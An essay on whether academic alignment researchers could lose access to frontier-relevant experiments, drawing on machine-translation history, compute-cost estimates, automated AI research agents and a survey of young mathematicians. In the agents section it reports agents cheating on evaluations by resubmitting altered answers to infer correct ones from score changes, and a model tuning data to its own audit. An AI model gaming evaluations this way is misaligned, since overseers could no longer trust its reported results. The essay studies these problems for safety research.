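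Companies like to stress the last of these motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He also claims that competitors take more interest in such a practice after a few candidates cite it as their reason for turning them down. He has an obvious stake in this account, and earlier in the year he warned his staff that a growing number of recruits were coming for the money. His account may fit people who join safety teams better than recruits in general, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

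Some academics have looked for a way around the choice between a university and a company. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, co-founded the nonprofit Transluce, which studies how AI models behave. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), he proposes training a model solely to answer questions about another model, such as whether it has a goal it would not disclose. The new model would learn from a large collection of experiments on the other one, practise on questions whose answers researchers can verify, and finally learn to reply in plain language.

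A nonprofit can hire full-time engineers for a project like this and publish its plans as it goes, which Transluce has promised to do. It still needs donors to pay for the training. To study a closed model, it would also have to run its experiments through the paid interface or persuade the developer to grant more access.

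## Whether a new paradigm would strand academic alignment researchers

Academic alignment researchers learn about frontier models partly by studying open-weight models, which companies build in much the same way. A new paradigm, or dominant way of building AI, could end that similarity. The researchers could then keep their jobs and skills but be stranded, unable to run the experiments or access the systems they need to answer current questions.

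The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. The way people build AI will change again.
2. The new way will need compute, data or access that universities lack.
3. Useful alignment research will have to study systems built in the new way.

If all three premises are true, university researchers will be stranded unless someone gives them what they lack. The history of machine translation offers some evidence on each.

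### Two upheavals in machine translation

At a 2005 workshop, Franz Och of Google showed that a translation system kept improving as it learned from more text. The largest version used more than a trillion words and over a thousand processor cores. Och had helped invent the method, which relied on counting words and phrases in large collections of text, but he had published nothing new since joining Google a year earlier. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe the reaction, which one of them witnessed. Professors expected reviewers to reject their grant applications, and PhD students feared that their dissertations no longer mattered.

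University groups took eight years to catch up. They pooled resources and wrote more efficient software, and in 2013 an academic team using modest hardware clearly won the field's contest in translation into English. Neural networks were then about to replace the approach. They soon swept the annual contests, Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and research on the older method quickly faded.

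This history supports the first premise, since a method that had dominated for a decade disappeared within a few years. The evidence for the second is mixed. Google's 2005 system needed machines that universities lacked, but academics helped start the neural era. Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, for example, helped introduce attention, the transformer's central technique, to translation.

The third premise holds for some kinds of research but not others. Many academics had tried to improve the older systems by adding grammar and meaning. Their methods often helped when there was little text to learn from, and Google tested the promising ones at full scale, but none survived. Work on evaluation lasted much better. Translation researchers had found that people who rank translations often contradict themselves, and that a single overall rating favours fluency over accuracy. Chatbot developers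 met the same problems when they began training models on human preferences. An alignment researcher who studies how to test models therefore probably has less to fear from a new paradigm than one who studies a peculiarity of transformers.

### When a group is stranded

A university group is stranded when both of these conditions hold:

- a useful experiment costs more than the group's budget
- cheaper substitutes, such as small or older open-weight models, no longer predict how frontier models behave

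A group that can't afford a large model can still learn from a small one if the results carry over to the large one. If they don't, the group can run a larger experiment if it has the money. But no group can experiment on a company's private weights without permission, whatever its budget.

By Barnett's estimates, the compute needed to develop a new pre-training method grew 2.5-fold a year, while a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing speed each year. If alignment experiments followed the same trend and budgets stayed flat, the shortfall would nearly double every year:

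2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.92

(2.5 ÷ 1.3)^5 ≈ 26

After five years, a group would need 26 times its budget to run an experiment that it could only just afford at the start. The result depends heavily on the rates:

| Yearly growth in compute per experiment | Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 26-fold |
| 1.9-fold (low end of Barnett's range) | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
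| 3.4-fold (high end of Barnett's range) | 1.3-fold | 120-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 13-fold |

Alignment experiments may well grow more slowly than this, because many of them fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. A group also has some time before a growing shortfall matters, if its experiments are cheap now. At the central rates,

years left = log(yearly budget ÷ cost of one experiment) ÷ log(1.92)

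A group whose typical experiment takes 1% of its yearly budget has about seven years before one experiment would use up the whole budget. If the experiment already takes 10%, the group has about three and a half years.

Whether the second condition also holds depends on what kind of paradigm arrives. Four possibilities lead to quite different results:

| New paradigm | Can universities afford useful experiments? | Do cheap substitutes predict the frontier? | Likely result |
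|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and published | Yes, for some years | Mostly | Universities take part early and fall behind later |
| Developed in secret | Outsiders do not know which experiments to run | Not if they lack the new method | Universities are stranded until someone publishes or copies the method |
| AI agents do the research | Yes, with a few agents | For some measurable problems | Universities contribute, but companies do far more |
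| Small models mislead | Only on small models | No | Universities are stranded on questions about large models |

### A cheap, published paradigm

Universities could compete in deep learning for about five years after AlexNet appeared in 2012. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards, its creators published their methods, and industry-only teams did not take the lead in large models until 2017.

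A similar opening today might be shorter. Suppose the first useful projects in a new paradigm take 120 GPU-days each, including trial runs, or about ten times AlexNet's final run. A group with four GPUs has 1,460 GPU-days a year and can run 12 such projects. If the compute each project needs outgrows hardware by a factor of 1.92 a year, a single project will fill the group's whole year after about 3.8 years. If the compute per project doubles every 3.4 months, as it did for the leading models between 2012 and 2018, that will happen after 1.1 years. Universities lasted longer than that after 2012, partly because smaller projects remained useful.

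Companies could also scale up a new method much faster now than they could after AlexNet, when researchers needed several years to learn how to train one model on many GPUs. A company today already has the cluster, the engineers and AI agents that can adapt the software, so it could find out within weeks of reading about a promising method whether it works at large scale.

This advantage would shrink if the new paradigm needed different chips. Saphra and colleagues point out that past methods succeeded partly because they suited the available hardware. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionately less power. When that stopped, manufacturers sought speed by running many simple processors side by side, and neural networks happened to suit those chips. A method that ran badly on GPUs would make part of the companies' huge stock of them less valuable and give others time to catch up.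 Saphra and colleagues advise researchers to write algorithms for likely future hardware before it is widely available. A university can take that kind of risk, though several AI companies now design their own chips and could move quickly once the new approach worked.

### A paradigm that companies develop in secret

Google's 2005 translation system surprised academics, but they already knew the method behind it, so they only had to find a way to do the same thing with fewer resources. A secret paradigm would be harder for them to respond to, because outsiders wouldn't know what to build.

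Models that reason at length before answering are the closest recent example of a new paradigm. OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining how it had trained the model. Within months, DeepSeek had published the weights of a comparable model, and "s1: Simple test-time scaling" had described a small one that academics fine-tuned in seven GPU-hours. Secrecy delayed outsiders by only months. But they could see from OpenAI's product what was possible, and s1 built on models that other companies had already trained.

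If a company used a new kind of model only internally, outside researchers would have much less information about it. This matters more for alignment than for most research. Someone who wants to build a better model can still benefit from rediscovering a secret method a year later. But alignment researchers want to know how a system misbehaves before many people depend on it, so a year's delay could remove most of the value of their work.

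### AI agents that do the research

Until recently, a company with more money could buy more chips, but it could only hire good researchers slowly. AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments now let a company turn compute directly into research labour. Two experiments at Anthropic give an idea of what this labour costs.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the strong student had 4 billion. The score was

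(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (result of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in model queries and computing time, or $22 per agent-hour.

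Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and test it on a small open-weight model, with about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

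These agents cost about $4 an hour in model queries, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, and giving each its own GPU at $3.70 an hour would add about $890. At present, a university group could run the same search on one problem for less than $2,000 plus the cost of evaluation, and the team has published its code.

The agents' best methods also beat every idea from 28 experienced human researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from about 150 attempts per problem, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. Choosing the best of so many noisy results also makes the winning method look better than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was not direct.

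The larger threat to universities is the number of agents a company can afford. Suppose a university group has five people and $20,000 a year for agents, while a company team has 20 people and $20 million. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, the company has four times as many human hours. At $22 an hour, agents add about 900 hours at the university and 900,000 at the company, which gives the company about 87 times as many total hours. If an hour of an agent's work is worth a tenth of a person's, the company still has about 13 times as much labor.

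More hours don't bring proportionately more progress on a single problem. The agents in the first experiment scored 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement on that measure. A small budget can achieve a lot on one well-defined question, and the company's advantage is that it can work on hundreds of questions at once.

Someone must also define the questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat. Their agents found several ways to cheat that the team hadn't predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see from the new score which answer was correct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but they didn't report any method it produced as a success.

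Designing good evaluations depends more on careful thought than on a large cluster, which suits universities. Saphra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the history of translation, before agents could do research. They argued that more data and hardware bring predictable but shrinking gains, while a better way to measure quality can show researchers something new. The main difficulty is that many alignment questions have no simple score, and the agents' success is weak evidence about those questions. Evaluating a closed model may also require access that a university lacks.

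### Young mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics gives a partial preview of how academics might react. Pure mathematicians rarely needed much computing power, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve well-known open problems one after another. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, also reports that 76% expected it to become harder to get a tenure-track job and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

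Access to AI already varied with money. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least partly themselves, 23% had access through a university or department, and 12% got it free from an AI company. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of all respondents used a $200-a-month plan. Unequal access to compute was one of the few worries respondents shared regardless of their overall view of AI.

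One respondent feared that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use than pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc. At $22 per agent-hour, $40,000 buys about 1,800 hours, roughly what a postdoc works in a year, so an agent is not much cheaper. This comparison slightly understates the saving, because the $22 includes GPU time that a postdoc in alignment would also need. At $4 an hour for model queries alone, $40,000 buys 10,000 hours. The saving therefore depends a lot on how much computing the work requires.

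The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. The survey also recorded intentions rather than departures, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions on October 6.

The parallel with alignment is limited in other ways too. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a model is safe. Demand for alignment research should also grow as AI becomes more capable. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk from AI and believed they could make a difference. Still, the answers suggest a loss that the two conditions for being stranded don't cover. Most of these mathematicians could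 keep working as before, but many doubted that the work was still worth doing. According to DeepTech, more than half would not want a career spent mainly explaining proofs found by machines. Alignment researchers might feel the same if their main task became checking methods that agents had found.

### Small models that mislead

Some of the best ideas from small experiments stop working in larger models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' most successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but the gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, so a better version might have worked. A university group would probably never have learned of the problem, because it could not have run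 the test.

Researchers working with small models can also overlook good ideas. In the same project, methods based on trial and error or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were too weak to benefit from them. The team thinks these methods might work in more capable models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had better results. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, a method developed on one model also helped a model with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many weights. But the largest of these models had 14 billion weights, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The results support using small models to choose what to test next, but they are weak evidence about frontier models.

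Useful experiments could also cost more if they have to run longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some serious failures will appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If one attempt took three days instead of 30 minutes, a GPU could run only one attempt in the time it now takes to run 144. Short tests would miss these failures, and universities would be unable to afford long ones.

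### Whether the gap could close again

Saphra and colleagues argue that differences in scale are usually temporary. In machine translation, each equal improvement required doubling the amount of training text. After Google trained on a large part of the web, further gains required doubling the hardware or waiting for better chips. Well-funded teams looked for quicker gains elsewhere, and academics used the time to catch up. Saphra and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with modern language models. Many small laboratories considered Google's BERT too expensive when it appeared in 2018, but a few years later it ran on a laptop.

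The BERT example shows how quickly a fixed target becomes affordable, but frontier models keep using more compute. Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that the needs of language models have grown much faster than Moore's law. In the eight years that academics needed to catch up in translation, Moore's law would have given them about 16 times as much computing power for the same money. If companies stopped scaling up today and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, better hardware alone would take about 31 years to close the 260,000-fold gap between the 1-billion-weight Pythia model and Grok 4.

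Better software would shorten this period, as it did in machine translation. Saphra and colleagues also argue that an efficient method developed on cheap hardware usually works at industrial scale. FlashAttention did, but methods that change what a model learns scale up less reliably.

Alignment researchers, however, only need models similar enough to the frontier to show the same problems; they don't need to match Grok 4. Companies that publish weights have so far supplied such models. The gap that matters most to these researchers therefore depends less on the price of chips than on whether companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba keep releasing their models and adopt the new paradigm when it comes.

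### Moving elsewhere and the loss of independent scrutiny

A stranded researcher can take a job or a short placement at a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Jiaxin Wen, who worked on both experiments with automated researchers, is at Berkeley, and part of the work took place in Anthropic's fellowship programme. These options solve much of the problem for the individual, and alignment research as a whole may gain if people do better work where they have more compute and access.

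The public would lose some independent checking. In the main experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking and reviewed the attempts that looked like cheating. A blind spot in the model could affect all three roles. The team used hidden test data and public benchmarks, which make an undetected error less likely, but an outside group could also repeat the work with another company's models in each role. At about $2,000 per problem, this is one of the cheaper checks a university could make.

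Outsiders cannot repeat the most important test, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had tuned its data to the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the two results may be less close than they look. An independent researcher with access to both models could check this by testing them on other kinds of misbehaviour.

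Government institutes can do some of this. But a government has its own interests, and it can change an institute's priorities or cut its budget. A tenured professor can pursue an unpopular question for years and publish the answer. Losing a few such professors would slow the development of new alignment methods only slightly. It could do more harm to public trust in the results, because the remaining experts would mostly work for the companies that build the models or the governments that oversee them.

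### Training academics under short and long timelines

Whether it is worth training more academics now depends on how soon the most important alignment work must be done. The table compares a new PhD student, who takes five years to qualify and meanwhile does 30% as much useful work as a full researcher, with an experienced scientist from a nearby field who retrains in six months. It shows how much useful work each has done by a given deadline, measured in years of a full researcher's time.

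| Years until the deadline | New PhD student | Retrained scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19.5 |

With three years left, the retrained scientist contributes almost three times as much. With 20 years left, the difference is under 20%, and a limited number of experienced scientists are willing to switch. Short timelines therefore favour fellowships, retraining and access to existing models for people who already have the skills. Long timelines favour PhD programmes, especially because some graduates will train students of their own.

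AI agents could weaken the case for both. If they took over most research on measurable problems within five years, today's new students would graduate into a field that needed fewer people to propose and test methods. More of the remaining work would be choosing problems, designing evaluations and judging whether a result is sound. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends a similar shift for mathematicians. It proposes that universities judge students and job candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less by papers alone, which AI can now help anyone produce.

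Long timelines also leave more time for another paradigm change. A student who learns only how to analyze the internals of today's transformers takes a bigger risk than one who also learns statistics, experimental design and how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to. If the important decisions are only three years away, the narrower training may be the better choice, because those decisions will probably concern models much like the current ones.
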